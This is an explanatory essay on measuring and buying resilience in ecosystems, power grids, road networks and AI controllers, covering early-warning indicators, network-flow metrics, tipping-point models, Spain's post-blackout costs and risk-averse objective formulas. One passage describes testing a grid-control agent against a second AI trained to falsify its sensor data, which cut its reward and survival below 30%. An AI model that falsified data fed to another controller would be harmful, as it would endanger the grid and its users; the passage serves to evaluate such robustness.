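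In the Amazon model, the basin shrinks as the climate dries but the return rate stays the same, so critical slowing down never occurs to give a warning. Menck and colleagues attribute this to the model's strong nonlinearity and report that a driven pendulum can behave similarly. The forest equation changes abruptly at $C_{\text{crit}}$, but a real forest might change more gradually, which could restore some of the warning.

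A large shock can also make a system collapse while its ordinary fluctuations still look normal. Another problem is that a grid can fail quickly. The three losses of generation that began the Iberian cascade happened within about 21 seconds, so an indicator based on slower recovery would have had to give a warning well before the first loss, while there was still time to switch on the idle reactors by hand.

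### Setting efficiency against reserve

Ecologists have also tried to measure resilience from the structure of a network alone. Ulanowicz, Goerner and colleagues (2009), in *Quantifying sustainability*, worked from the flows between its parts, such as the carbon that passes from prey to predator. Let $T_{ij}$ be the flow from part $i$ to part $j$, $T_{i\cdot}$ everything leaving $i$, $T_{\cdot j}$ everything entering $j$, and $T$ the total of all flows. They define two quantities:

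$$A = \sum_{i,j} T_{ij} \log \frac{T_{ij}\,T}{T_{i\cdot}T_{\cdot j}}, \qquad \Phi = -\sum_{i,j} T_{ij} \log \frac{T_{ij}^2}{T_{i\cdot}T_{\cdot j}}$$

Ascendency ($A$) is high when flows follow a few definite routes, and Ulanowicz and colleagues treat it as a measure of efficiency. Reserve ($\Phi$) is high when there are many alternative routes. Ascendency's share of their sum, $\alpha = A/(A + \Phi)$, runs from 0 to 1.

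In the cypress wetlands of Florida, for example, carbon passes from prawns to alligators through turtles, large fish and snakes. The total flow is 102.6 milligrams of carbon per square metre a year, and $\alpha$ is about 0.31. The fish are the most efficient route. If they displaced the turtles and snakes, the total flow would rise to 121.8 and $\alpha$ to 1, with no reserve left. A disease that killed the fish would then cut the alligators off from the prawns. With turtles and snakes still present, the same disease might reduce the total flow only to 99.7, while the reserve fell by almost half.

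These are hypothetical extremes, and they make a reasonable case that a network can have too little reserve. It is much harder to say how much is enough. Ulanowicz and colleagues score a network's balance as

$$F = -e\,\alpha^{\beta} \ln \alpha^{\beta}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718 and $\beta$ is an adjustable constant. The score is zero at both extremes and highest at $\alpha = e^{-1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the best value of $\alpha$ is $1/e$, or about 0.37, a figure that later researchers often treat as nature's own optimum.

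Ulanowicz and colleagues saw no reason why the best balance should fall at $1/e$ merely because the formula peaks there, so they introduced $\beta$ to let them estimate the optimum from data. Their ecosystem data were too sparse to determine $\beta$, but the ecosystems clustered in a range they called the "window of vitality". They took the centre of this window as the safest guess, which gave an optimal $\alpha$ of 0.46. However, they had chosen one edge of the window arbitrarily, and they noted that newer, more detailed food webs tended to have lower values of $\alpha$.

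Whether an ecosystem counts as too efficient depends on which optimum is used. Cone Spring, a small ecosystem, has an $\alpha$ of 0.418, so it has room to become more efficient if the optimum is 0.46 but is already too efficient if the optimum is 0.37. The window came from comparing real ecosystems with randomly assembled networks, which does not establish that ecosystems outside it collapse.

Some networks cannot reach the supposed optimum of $\alpha = 1/e$. Wei and Zhou (2026), in *On the existence of Ulanowicz's optimal structural resilience in complex networks*, proved that it is impossible with two nodes. With three or more, some arrangement of flows always achieves it if the designer can open any link, but not necessarily if the links are fixed. For example, in one family of symmetric rings with more than four nodes, no arrangement achieves it when flows can pass only between neighbours.

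Wei and Zhou also point out that the measure leaves out costs, capacity limits and disturbances. Leaving out capacity is a serious flaw for a power grid. Multiplying every flow by the same factor does not change $\alpha$, so five lines at 80% of their limits get the same score as five lines at 98%, although only the first group could lose a line without overloading the others. Ulanowicz and colleagues' final measure of robustness multiplies $F$ by the total flow, so it would rate the more heavily loaded group 22.5% higher.

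Power engineers have used the measure anyway. *An Ecological Robustness-Oriented Approach for Power System Network Expansion* (2021) reports that grids score much lower than food webs, and that adding and altering connections raises the score. In *An Extended Model for Ecological Robustness to Capture Power System Resilience*, Huang, Davis and Poor (2023) examined whether a higher score also means fewer failures, using a 24-node test grid and a simplified model of the British grid. They compared scores for several ways of operating each grid with the results of simulated outages in which several components failed.

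On the 24-node grid, the score matched the outage results only when Huang and colleagues calculated it from reactive power. This makes sense because most of the problems in those simulations involved voltage. On the British model, the score based on real power, the kind that does useful work, again did not match. Counting generators at the same node separately raised the score on both grids, even though the equipment was identical. The measure can therefore be useful, but an analyst has to know which flow matters before calculating the score, and scores from different studies may not be comparable.

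### Measures for AI controllers

When an AI controls a system, a tester can disturb either the system itself or the information the AI receives. The proposal by Tjhay and colleagues for agents that relieve overloaded power lines covers only disturbed information. Their software altered the measurements that reached the agent but not the simulated grid, so any harm to the grid came from the agent's response to false readings.

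They ran the grid once with true readings and once with altered ones, and compared the rewards. The area between the two reward curves is a version of lost service. They also recorded the lowest reward, how long performance took to reach it, and how long it took to recover. To see whether the grid itself had changed, they treated its state in each run as a list of numbers, $s$ and $s'$, and calculated the cosine similarity:

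$$\frac{\sum_i s_i s'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i s_i'^2}}$$

A value of 1 means that the two lists are in the same proportions. Like the ecological measure, this one doesn't register a change that scales every value equally, so raising every line from 80% to 98% of its limit leaves the similarity of their loadings at 1. Tjhay and colleagues mention that other distance measures would also work. One that registers absolute differences would avoid this problem.

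One study tested an agent on a 14-node grid in runs of up to 8,064 five-minute steps, or 28 days. Some disturbances were random faults, such as missing readings. The most damaging test used a second AI system, trained to choose when and how to falsify the data, which cut the agent's total reward and survival time to less than 30% of normal.

The area measure did not reflect this well. Per 1,000 steps, it was 47 when the chance of a new random fault at each step was 20%, 146 at 40%, and 78 when a fault appeared at every step. The trained attacker scored 109, less than the random faults at 40%, despite doing far more damage, possibly because a blackout ends the run and the rewards lost afterwards do not count. The corresponding area for the state of the grid rose steadily with the rate of random faults, from 7.6 to 13.5, but the trained attacker still fell in the middle, at 10.3. Both measures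 can therefore mislead unless survival time is reported with them.

A reward-based measure also misses whatever the reward leaves out. If the reward doesn't include spare margin, an agent could use it all up during a disturbance and still appear to have recovered completely.

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) proposes measures for robots that plan with language models. Its experiments covered 400 household tasks and ten planning methods in a simulator. The disturbances included changes to the robot's physical surroundings and to the objects it handled, as well as rewordings of its instructions. The main measure is recovery cost, the extra effort a robot needs to get back to acceptable progress:

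$$C_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{W} \sum_{t=t_d}^{t_r} \frac{\Delta\tau_t}{\tau_t^*}\, g_t$$

The sum runs from step $t_d$, when the robot goes off course, to step $t_r$, when it is back on course. $W$ is the work that would normally remain at $t_d$, and $\Delta\tau_t/\tau_t^*$ is the time a step takes relative to normal. The term $g_t$ combines excess planning, excess movement, and lost progress or added risk.

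Among tasks the robots completed, physical disturbances raised the average recovery cost from 11.6 to 36.3, a difference that a success rate would not have shown. The methods Reflexion and CoPAL succeeded on similar shares of tasks, 56.3% and 55.8%, but their recovery costs were 57.3 and 11.9. A low recovery cost is not enough by itself, since ReAct had the lowest, at 6.5, but completed only 38.5% of its tasks.

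The study measures two other properties. Stability is the largest change in the robot's behaviour relative to the size of the disturbance. Stress capacity is the highest severity, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which the robot still performs acceptably. CoPAL had the highest stress capacity, at 0.85, and AgentEvolver the lowest, at 0.21. These figures depend on how the researchers defined a severity of 1 and acceptable performance. A language model also judges part of each robot's progress, so the model's errors can affect the scores.

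The properties can conflict. A change meant to help robots under high stress raised their completion score from 0.83 to 0.92, but also raised their recovery cost from 36.7 to 99.6. A single combined score would hide this tradeoff, and a developer could raise that score by sacrificing the property that a particular user needs most.

An AI controller can be resilient to false information without being resilient to physical damage, and vice versa. A grid controller that ignored its measurements and always issued the same instructions would be immune to falsified data but useless when a storm took out a line. Another controller might handle real line losses well because it relies on its measurements, which would also make it easy to mislead with false ones. A claim that an AI controller is resilient should specify which kind of resilience its developers tested.

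### Shocks that nobody listed

Every measure so far depends on a disturbance that has happened, one that someone has simulated, or an assumption about which threshold matters. No one can estimate the probability of surviving a shock that hasn't been recorded or simulated, because there is nothing to sample. Huang and colleagues criticise most grid measures for covering specific hazards and neglecting a system's general ability to absorb disturbances, but their alternative also relies on a proxy.

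One proxy for resilience is how well a system works after some of its components are removed, whatever the cause of their failure. A storm, a cyberattack and a faulty switch may all disable the same three power lines, so a grid that keeps working without them has some protection against all three causes. A grid with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, so engineers have to test a sample or pick the combinations they expect to be worst. The method assumes that an unfamiliar shock will have the same effect as losing components, so it would miss a controller that keeps running on false data.

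Another way to measure resilience is to make a known disturbance steadily worse until the system fails, which is how stress capacity is measured. The result may carry over to an unfamiliar shock that strains the same part of the system. Engineers can also count unused reserves and alternative routes without specifying what will make them necessary. But each kind of reserve protects against only some problems. Unused line capacity, for example, did not protect the Iberian grid from the 2025 blackout.

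A tester can withhold some kinds of disturbance from an AI controller's developers and use them only in the final test. This shows whether the controller can handle events that were absent from its training. The tester still has to think of those events, so the result is better evidence about similar shocks than about ones nobody has imagined.

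## What resilience costs, and when maximising reward already buys it

An operator who can measure resilience must still decide how much of it to buy. Spare line capacity, idle generators and uncaught fish all cost something in ordinary years, and an operator can always pay for more. An economist might object that resilience is not a separate aim, because collapses reduce output and so already count against any policy that causes them. If a controller maximises expected reward, and the reward accounts for the true probability and severity of rare disasters, it will keep as much margin as is worthwhile. Rewarding resilience separately would count the same harm twice.

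The five-line grid supports this objection. Once the simulator included line failures and the reward penalised cascading failures, the controller kept spare capacity without its designers having to add resilience as a separate objective.

### How much reserve is worth buying

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a grid with no reserve can expect to lose £80 million a year to blackouts. Each 100 MW of reserve costs £3 million a year and halves whatever loss remains. The first 100 MW saves £40 million a year. Going from 300 to 400 MW saves £5 million, which is still worth it. Going from 400 to 500 MW would make blackouts rarer, but it would save only £2.5 million, which is less than it costs. The operator should therefore stop at 400 MW and accept an expected loss of £5 million a year.

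Now suppose the operator does not know whether the loss without reserve would be £80 million or £800 million a year, and the two are equally likely. The table gives the total yearly cost of the reserve plus expected blackouts, in millions of pounds.

| Reserve | If the loss is £80 million | If the loss is £800 million | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 MW | 17.0 | 62.0 | 39.5 |
| 700 MW | 21.6 | 27.3 | 24.4 |
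| 800 MW | 24.3 | 27.1 | 25.7 |

The best choice is 700 MW, much closer to the 800 MW that suits the worse case than to the 400 MW that suits the better one, because buying too little reserve costs far more than buying too much. An ordinary expected-value calculation already accounts for this difference, so much of what people call prudence needs no special objective.

But the calculation depends on how much the future counts, whether the average is the right thing to maximise, and whether anyone knows the probabilities.

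### Collapse, recovery and the discount factor

Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2018), in *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe*, examined the first of these with a very simple model. Each year a system is either prosperous or degraded. A cautious manager receives a reward of $r_l$ in every prosperous year and never causes a collapse. A risky manager receives a larger reward, $r_h$, but has a probability $\delta$ of causing a collapse in each prosperous year. A manager receives no reward in the year of a collapse or while the system is degraded. During degraded years, either manager eases the pressure, and the system recovers with probability $\rho$ a year.

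The value of a policy is a weighted average of its future rewards, with later years counting for less if the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. In the prosperous state ($p$), the cautious policy is worth exactly $r_l$, because it earns that every year. The risky policy is worth

$$v(p) = r_h\,\frac{(1-\delta)\bigl(1-(1-\rho)\gamma\bigr)}{1-(1-\delta-\rho)\gamma}$$

in the prosperous state and

$$v(d) = r_h\,\frac{(1-\delta)\,\rho\,\gamma}{1-(1-\delta-\rho)\gamma}$$

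in the degraded state ($d$).

Barfuss and colleagues call a policy optimal if no other policy has a higher value in either state. A policy is sustainable if every state the system eventually visits under it is worth at least a minimum that society chooses. A policy is safe if it eventually keeps the system in the prosperous state for good. The risky policy is never safe in this sense, however small $\delta$ is.

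For fisheries, they assume that a collapse takes about 20 years to arrive and a recovery about 50. They convert an average time of $N$ years into a yearly probability of $1/(N+1)$, which makes $\delta$ about 0.048 and $\rho$ about 0.020. Let the risky reward be 1 and the cautious reward 0.5.

| Discount factor | Risky policy, prosperous state | Risky policy, degraded state | Cautious policy, prosperous state |
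|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

With a discount factor of 0.95, the risky policy is optimal. It is unsustainable if the minimum is 0.3, because the degraded state is worth only 0.16. With a factor of 0.97, the cautious policy is slightly better. The two policies tie at a factor of about 0.968, or a discount rate of 3.3% a year. Two economists who agreed on every fact about the fish would therefore give opposite advice if one discounted at 3% and the other at 5%.

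In the long run, the risky policy leaves the system degraded in about 71% of years and earns an average of 0.28, little more than half of what the cautious policy earns. A manager who chooses it at a discount factor of 0.95 has calculated correctly, because that factor gives the good early years more weight than the bad decades that follow.

Barfuss and colleagues found that the conflicts persist without discounting. If a collapse takes 100 years to arrive instead of 20, the undiscounted value of the risky policy is 0.66, higher than that of the cautious policy, although the system is degraded in about a third of years. Adding up rewards assumes that good years for one generation can make up for half a century without reward for another, and whether choosing the risky policy is a mistake depends on whether they can.

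Barfuss and colleagues also sampled all five parameters evenly between 0 and 1. The three criteria agreed, either all approving a policy or all rejecting it, in about 45% of this range. In the most common disagreement, a risky policy was optimal but neither sustainable nor safe. The 45% is a poor guide to how often the criteria agree for real managers, because even sampling includes many systems that collapse within a year or two, and because the definition of safety allows no risk.

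Barfuss and colleagues' rough estimates for real systems are more informative. Farmland may take about 100 years to degrade and 300 to recover. With the same rewards as before, the risky policy is worth 0.77 at a discount factor of 0.97 but only 0.25 without discounting, because discounting gives little weight to harm that comes so late. For the climate, all three criteria favour caution if a collapse would take about 20 years or less to arrive. If it would take 50 years or more, optimisation probably favours the risky policy. They present these cases as illustrations, since each reduces a complicated system to two states.

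A power grid usually recovers within days, so discounting hardly changes the cost of a blackout. The price assigned to lost supply matters much more. One day without power every 20 years removes only about 0.014% of supply, so a controller that values lost supply at its ordinary price should not pay even 0.1% more for power to prevent it. If lost supply is valued at 100 times that price, as in the OPA blackout model, the controller should pay up to about 1.4% more.

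Discounting matters if a controller can wear out equipment or postpone maintenance. A controller that acts every five minutes needs a discount factor of about 0.9999997 for next year's reward to count for 97% as much as this year's. The common setting is 0.99.

### Firebreaks and the largest fires

A manager who doesn't discount future rewards and knows every probability can still build a system prone to enormous losses. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle imagined a forester who chooses where to plant trees on a grid and where to leave gaps as firebreaks. A spark then lands on the grid, and is more likely to land in some places than in others. If it hits a tree, it burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The yield is the share of the grid still covered in trees afterwards.

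Carlson and Doyle planted trees one at a time, always where the next tree would raise the expected yield most. On a 32 by 32 grid, this produced yields above 0.9, far better than random planting. The resulting forest had compact patches of trees separated by clear firebreaks.

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, worked out why fire sizes in such a forest have a heavy tail. (This is a different Newman from the blackout researcher.) If sparks land with density $p$ in some part of the forest, the patches there should have an area of

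$$s = \left(\frac{c}{p}\right)^{2/3}$$

where $c$ depends on the cost of firebreaks. Firebreaks take up land that could hold trees, so they are worth building only where sparks are common. Where sparks are 100 times rarer, the best patches are about 22 times as large.

Suppose the sparks follow a bell curve around one spot. The chance that a spark lands anywhere with a density below $p$ is then proportional to $p$ itself. Those are the places with patches larger than $s$, and the formula makes $p$ proportional to $s^{-3/2}$. Therefore

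$$P(\text{fire larger than } s) \propto s^{-3/2}$$

When the fire size is ten times larger, the probability is only about 32 times lower. The forester created this heavy tail, which the sparks did not have, by leaving the largest patches where fires were least likely. Carlson and Doyle thought power grids had similar features. If so, good design is another possible explanation for the heavy tail in blackout sizes.

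The optimised forest is also fragile in ways its expected yield does not reflect. A single tree growing in a firebreak can let a fire through to the next patch. If sparks start to land evenly across the forest, the largest patches are hit most often, and large fires become more common than small ones. Carlson and Doyle mention that engineers often accept less than the peak yield to guard against such surprises. They also stress that the model has little to do with real forestry.

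Newman and colleagues then gave the forester an aversion to large losses. She maximises the expected value of

$$u(s) = \frac{(1-s)^{\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

where $s$ is the share of the forest that burns. When $\alpha = 1$, she cares only about the average. Lower values give more weight to large fires, and below zero, losing the whole forest is infinitely bad. Her best patch sizes then satisfy

$$p\,s^{3/2}(1-s)^{\alpha-1} = \lambda$$

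with $\lambda$ a constant that depends on how much land she gives to firebreaks. The table applies this formula, with patches fixed at 1% of the forest where sparks are most common.

| Frequency of sparks | Patch size, maximising yield ($\alpha = 1$) | Patch size, $\alpha = -3$ | Patch size, $\alpha = -5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 times lower | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| 500 times lower | 63% | 27% | 23% |

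A risk-averse forester builds firebreaks in places where fires hardly ever start, which looks like waste to anyone who maximises yield.

Resilience reduced yield only slightly in a simulated forest on a grid of 128 by 128 squares. The mean yield was 0.904 when yield was maximised, 0.900 with $\alpha = -3$ and 0.888 with $\alpha = -5$. These are losses of about 0.4% and 1.8%, and in exchange, fires that destroyed the entire forest no longer occurred. Newman and colleagues warn that the loss could be larger in other models or where firebreaks are expensive. They also suspect, but have not tested, that smaller patches would limit the damage from a faulty firebreak or a change in where sparks land.

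### Whether the average is the right target

Newman and colleagues compare the yield-maximising forester to a gambler who maximises his expected winnings. Suppose the gambler can bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that lands in his favour 60% of the time. Staking everything on every toss maximises his expected wealth, which after ten tosses is 6.2 times his starting money, but by then he has a 99.4% chance of being bankrupt. If he stakes a fifth of his money each time, he can never lose it all and typically gains about 2% a toss.

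His expected winnings come almost entirely from a tiny chance of becoming very rich. A company with 1,000 independent plants could reasonably rely on the average outcome, because good luck at some plants would offset bad luck at others. A country with one grid cannot spread its risk this way.

Someone defending the objection can answer that the gambler and the forester should maximise utility rather than money or timber. That is right, but it leaves a much weaker objection, which is that a controller will choose the right amount of resilience if its designers have already written the right aversion to large losses into its reward. Most advocates of resilience are asking designers to do something very similar.

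The calculation also has to include everyone's losses. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) divides Carlson and Doyle's forest among several owners and treats their single forester as a special case. Suppose a firebreak costs one owner £3 million and prevents expected losses of £2 million on her land and £2 million on her neighbour's. If she built it, the two owners together would gain, but she would lose £1 million. In Spain before the 2025 blackout, generators that supplied too little voltage control faced no penalty, so they too had little reason to provide protection that mostly benefited others.

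### A threshold that nobody has located

The forester knows where sparks tend to land, and the fishery manager knows the chance of a collapse, but real managers often do not know where a threshold is and may learn its position only by moving towards it. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) analyses this situation for a manager who draws on a reserve that also fluctuates at random. The threshold is fixed, but she knows only how likely it is to be at each level. If the reserve falls to the threshold, the system moves permanently to a poorer regime that still yields some reward.

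She learns about the threshold only when the reserve reaches a new low. Suppose the reserve has never been below 60, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 60. Letting the reserve fall to 50 carries a one-in-six chance of collapse. If there is no collapse, she can return to 50 as often as she likes without risk, but going on to 40 carries a one-in-five chance.

Under some conditions, the best policy is to let the reserve grow to a ceiling and take whatever is above it. The ceiling falls as the reserve's record low falls, because a system that has survived a deep trough must have a threshold that is lower still. Uncertainty about the threshold makes the manager less cautious, since the ceiling is lower than it would be if she knew that the threshold lay exactly at the record low.

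In other conditions, no best policy exists. The manager holds more reserve than she wants and would like to take a large amount at once, but that might push the reserve well past the threshold and leave too little for the poorer regime. She does better to draw it down quickly but continuously, so that she can stop as soon as the system tips. Drawing it down faster always improves the result slightly, so there is no best speed, and Décamps and colleagues describe the near-optimal policy as finding the threshold "as fast as possible".

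A correct calculation can thus recommend moving straight towards a threshold, because the manager discounts the future and can live with the poorer regime. The advice also depends on the threshold staying where it is. On the raft whose cargo keeps growing, a movement that was safe last year may not be safe now. Similarly, the reserve manager would be wrong to shrink her buffer after a near miss caused by a rising threshold.

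An AI controller that learns on live equipment faces the same choice about how close to get to a threshold. One that learns in a simulator can cross thresholds without real consequences, but it will find only those that the simulator's designers included.

### Delays in 40 American cities

Road networks offer some evidence of how steep the trade-off is in practice. Ganin, Kitsak and colleagues (2017), in *Resilience and efficiency in transportation networks*, modelled traffic in 40 US urban areas. They measured efficiency by the hours a peak-time commuter loses to delays each year. Then they slowed a random 5% of road links to 1 km/h, recalculated the traffic and recorded the additional delay. The links stay slow throughout, so the additional delay measures robustness but not how fast a city clears its roads.

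Los Angeles and San Francisco have similar delays on ordinary days. The blocked roads increased delays by 9.5% in Los Angeles, where traffic spread onto smaller streets, and by 56% in San Francisco, where it built up on the main highways. Traffic in Virginia Beach, Providence and Jacksonville normally flows well but becomes congested under mild stress.

Across the 40 cities, those with longer delays on ordinary days also tended to have more additional delay when roads closed, with a correlation of 0.49. This is the opposite of what we would expect if cities generally had to choose between efficiency and robustness. Ganin and colleagues describe the two delays as uncorrelated, which is hard to reconcile with that figure, although ordinary delay accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in additional delay.

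They also warn that investing only to reduce ordinary delays may increase tail risk. Their comparison cannot confirm this, because it does not follow any city before and after an investment. The positive correlation does not refute it either, because a well-planned city can do better than a badly planned one on both ordinary delays and tail risk and still have to choose between them when it spends its next million dollars.

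The model leaves out public transport, and it overestimated the yearly delay in New York at 108 hours, when the observed figure was 72. Still, planners seem to concentrate on ordinary days. *Lack of Resilience in Transportation Networks* (2019), which connects the same road model to a model of regional economies, notes that the main motive for transport investment is to reduce delay, and that planners design projects to improve efficiency.

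### The price of Spain's reinforced grid

Since Spain's 2025 blackout, the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, has run the grid in a "reinforced" mode, in which more gas and nuclear plants generate to keep it stable. Its *‘Reinforced’ scheduling accounts for 2.34% of total electricity system costs* (2025) puts the cost at €422 million from May to October 2025. In October, a household using 300 kWh a month paid about 3 cents a day for it. By March 2026 the operator's total had reached €666 million, according to The Olive Press (2026).

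Others give much higher figures. Endesa's chief executive, José Bogas, told a Senate committee that the services linked to reinforced operation could cost around €1.1 billion, according to Murcia Today's *Why electricity bills still feel high nearly a year after Spain's blackout*. The ministry responsible for energy replied that this was a small part of the bill and that consumer prices had fallen. Economía Digital's *El sector eléctrico y CEOE critican un sobrecoste de 2.680 millones* (2026) reports that the power sector and the employers' federation put the excess cost at €2.68 billion.

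The largest figures would overstate the cost of resilience because they cover more than the response to the blackout. El Periódico de la Energía's *Eléctricas y gran industria cifran en 4.750 millones el coste* (2026) reports an industry estimate of €4.75 billion for all system-operation services up to mid-November, an increase of 38%. The consultancy EY says these services already cost more than €2.7 billion in 2024, before the blackout, and links their growth partly to the rising share of renewables.

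Whether reinforced operation is worth the money depends on how often it would prevent a national blackout, which nobody knows. The operator's €666 million over 11 months is about €730 million a year. If another blackout would cost €10 billion, an assumed figure, reinforced operation has to prevent one every 14 years to pay for itself, or one every 55 years if the cost would be €40 billion. Spain could run its grid this way for decades without learning which of these rates is closer to the actual one.

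Red Eléctrica (2026) says it creates no excess costs and guarantees security at the lowest cost. This is the economist's objection in practice, since it treats security as part of the service and paying for it as efficient. But the regulator cut the operator's incentive payment for 2025 by 84% because of forecasting errors and a surge in gas use to keep the grid stable, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026).

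An incentive payment influences a company's decisions as a reward influences an AI controller's. If a grid operator's payment falls when it spends more on reserves but does not reflect the added risk of having too few, the operator has a reason to run the grid with less margin. The regulator may still be right to penalise gas use if something cheaper could steady the voltage equally well.

The right amount of reserve also changes with its price. In November 2026 the operator raised by 60% what it pays factories to stand ready to disconnect, as Economía Digital's *Red Eléctrica dispara un 60% el pago a la industria por desconectarse* (2026) reports. It will be able to stop them up to 25 times in the first half of 2027. A controller trained on the old price would rely on the factories too much.

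### Cutting waste without losing resilience

Efficiency and resilience conflict once an operator is already getting its safety margin as efficiently as possible. If nobody can cut the flow quickly enough after a failure, five lines loaded to 98% of capacity cannot survive the loss of one, however well a controller dispatches the power stations. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives evidence of a similar limit for networks with linear dynamics. No design can maximise both a network's robustness to changes in its own connections and its efficiency at responding to outside signals.

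Many real systems are not close to any such limit, so their operators can improve one without giving up the other. In the fishery example, replacing the fixed quota with a share of the stock removed the threshold for collapse without lowering the equilibrium catch. In Spain, automatic switching would have turned the idle reactors into usable reserve without burning more gas.

An operator can test whether a component is wasteful by simulating failures with and without it. This is more reliable than measuring how often the component is used, because emergency reserves are idle most of the time by design. If removing a generator makes no difference to any plausible failure, the operator can probably do without it, but if removing it makes some failures much worse, the operator has to weigh that harm against the saving.

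Spain's gas plants are a case where substitution might work. According to EY, the European Commission has recommended that Spain take steps to reduce their use in reinforced operation. If wind and solar plants take over the voltage control, Spain can save the fuel and keep the margin. But conventional generators often fell short on voltage control before the blackout, so it would be sensible to check how the renewable plants perform during real disturbances before switching the gas plants off.

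## Ways to write resilience into an AI controller's objective

Once an operator has decided how much efficiency to give up for resilience, a designer has to express that decision as a formula for the controller to optimise. Several formulas are available, and they can produce opposite answers from the same facts.

In an invented example, a controller chooses between two plans for running a grid. Plan A costs 100 a day, plus a loss of 10,000 on one day in 1,000. Plan B costs 115 a day, plus a loss of 2,000 equally often. The average cost is 110 a day for A and 117 for B, so a controller that minimises average cost picks A.

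That choice depends on a probability that is hard to estimate. B becomes the cheaper plan once disasters are more frequent than about one day in 533. At that rate, a 1,000-day record would contain at most one disaster about 44% of the time, so an engineer relying on it could easily pick the wrong plan.

### Weighted sums and hard limits

The simplest formula adds a resilience score $R$ to the performance score $P$ of a policy $\pi$:

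$$J(\pi) = P(\pi) + w\,R(\pi)$$

The designer supplies the score and its weight $w$. The agent in the first section's small test grid lost reward in this way for overloads that a line failure would cause. In the two-plan example, $w$ could multiply the expected disaster loss, which makes the cost $100 + 10w$ for A and $115 + 2w$ for B. B has the lower cost if $w$ is above 1.875. A weight of 2 has the same effect as doubling the disaster frequency estimated from the data.

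A weight is only right for the prices the designer tuned it for. If higher fuel prices double the ordinary costs to 200 and 230, a controller with $w = 2$ switches from B to A, even though disasters are as bad as before.

Minimizing a weighted sum also rules out some reasonable compromises. Suppose plan C costs 109 a day and loses 6,000 in a disaster, which puts it between A and B on both counts. Its weighted cost is $109 + 6w$, and at every value of $w$ either A or B has a lower weighted cost. A designer who wanted something like C couldn't get it by adjusting the weight.

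A hard limit can select C. The standard version is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the controller solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Bigr] \le d$$

Here $c_t$ is the quantity to limit, such as overloads or lost supply, and $d$ is the limit. Training often handles the limit by adding a penalty whose weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays below it. The designer can then set the limit in megawatts or hours of lost supply, and the software adjusts the weight during training.

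The $\mathbb{E}$ in the constraint means that it limits only the average loss, so a controller told to keep expected disaster losses at 6 a day could run plan A on half of all days and plan B on the rest. This mix costs 113.5 a day, less than B or C alone, but exposes the grid to a loss of 10,000 half the time. If any single day's loss is capped at 5,000, the controller can't use A at all and chooses B. If the cap is 7,000, it chooses C.

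Hard limits have two other weaknesses. The objective doesn't reward a controller for staying well inside a limit, so the controller tends to use up whatever room the limit allows. And after a severe storm, there may be no action that satisfies every limit, and the formula then gives the controller no guidance.

### Averaging the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1% of days. For a loss $L$ and a worst share $q$, it equals

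$$\text{CVaR}_q(L) = \min_\eta \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(L - \eta,\, 0)\bigr] \right\}$$

The best value of $\eta$ is the loss at which the worst share begins. For plan A and the worst 1% of days, that is 100. The excess over 100, averaged across all days, is 10. Dividing this by 0.01 gives 1,000, and adding the 100 gives a CVaR of 1,100. The same calculation gives 315 for plan B, so a controller that minimises CVaR picks B. It would keep picking B unless disasters were rarer than about one day in 53,000, so a modest error in the probability of disaster no longer reverses the choice.

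The drawback of this stability is that ordinary days barely affect CVaR. With the same 1% share, the controller would still choose B if B cost 899 a day. Designers can avoid this by minimising the average cost subject to a limit on CVaR, or by minimising a weighted sum of the two.

CVaR also needs a simulator that produces disasters. If training includes none, the worst 1% of days cost 100 under A and 115 under B, and the controller picks A. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes another problem, called "blindness to success". A common training method adjusts the policy using only the worst runs, for example the worst 1%. If 5% of runs end in an identical total blackout, all the runs it uses have the same score. The scores then don't show which actions were better, and the method ignores the runs in which the agent kept the grid working. The paper proposes introducing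 risk aversion gradually and sampling difficult conditions more often.

A controller that uses CVaR can also abandon its earlier plan. Suppose a storm has a 10% chance of arriving, and the controller minimises the average loss in the worst 10% of outcomes. If the storm comes, it can accept a sure loss of 200, or a loss of 100 with a 5% chance of losing 1,000 more. Before the storm, the worst 10% of outcomes are all the stormy ones, so the controller plans to take the gamble, which has an average loss of 150. Once the storm has arrived, the worst 10% of the outcomes still possible average 600 under the gamble, so the controller switches to the sure loss.

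*Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) avoids such reversals by applying the risk measure at every step. In the storm example, the controller would plan from the start to take the certain loss. But the caution compounds from step to step, because the controller is in effect preparing for the worst 10% of the worst 10%.

### Preparing for the worst model

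A designer who distrusts every estimate of the probabilities can list a set of models $\mathcal{M}$ and minimise the expected loss under whichever is worst for the chosen policy:

$$\min_\pi \max_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \mathbb{E}_m[L(\pi)]$$

If the models' disaster rates range from one day in 2,000 to one in 400, the worst-case cost is 125 under A and 120 under B, so the controller picks B. If the highest rate is instead one in 600, the costs are 116.7 and 118.3, and it picks A. The choice depends on the most extreme model in the set, however unlikely that model is. A set that is too wide makes the controller accept extra cost to protect against almost anything, while one that is too narrow gives false confidence.

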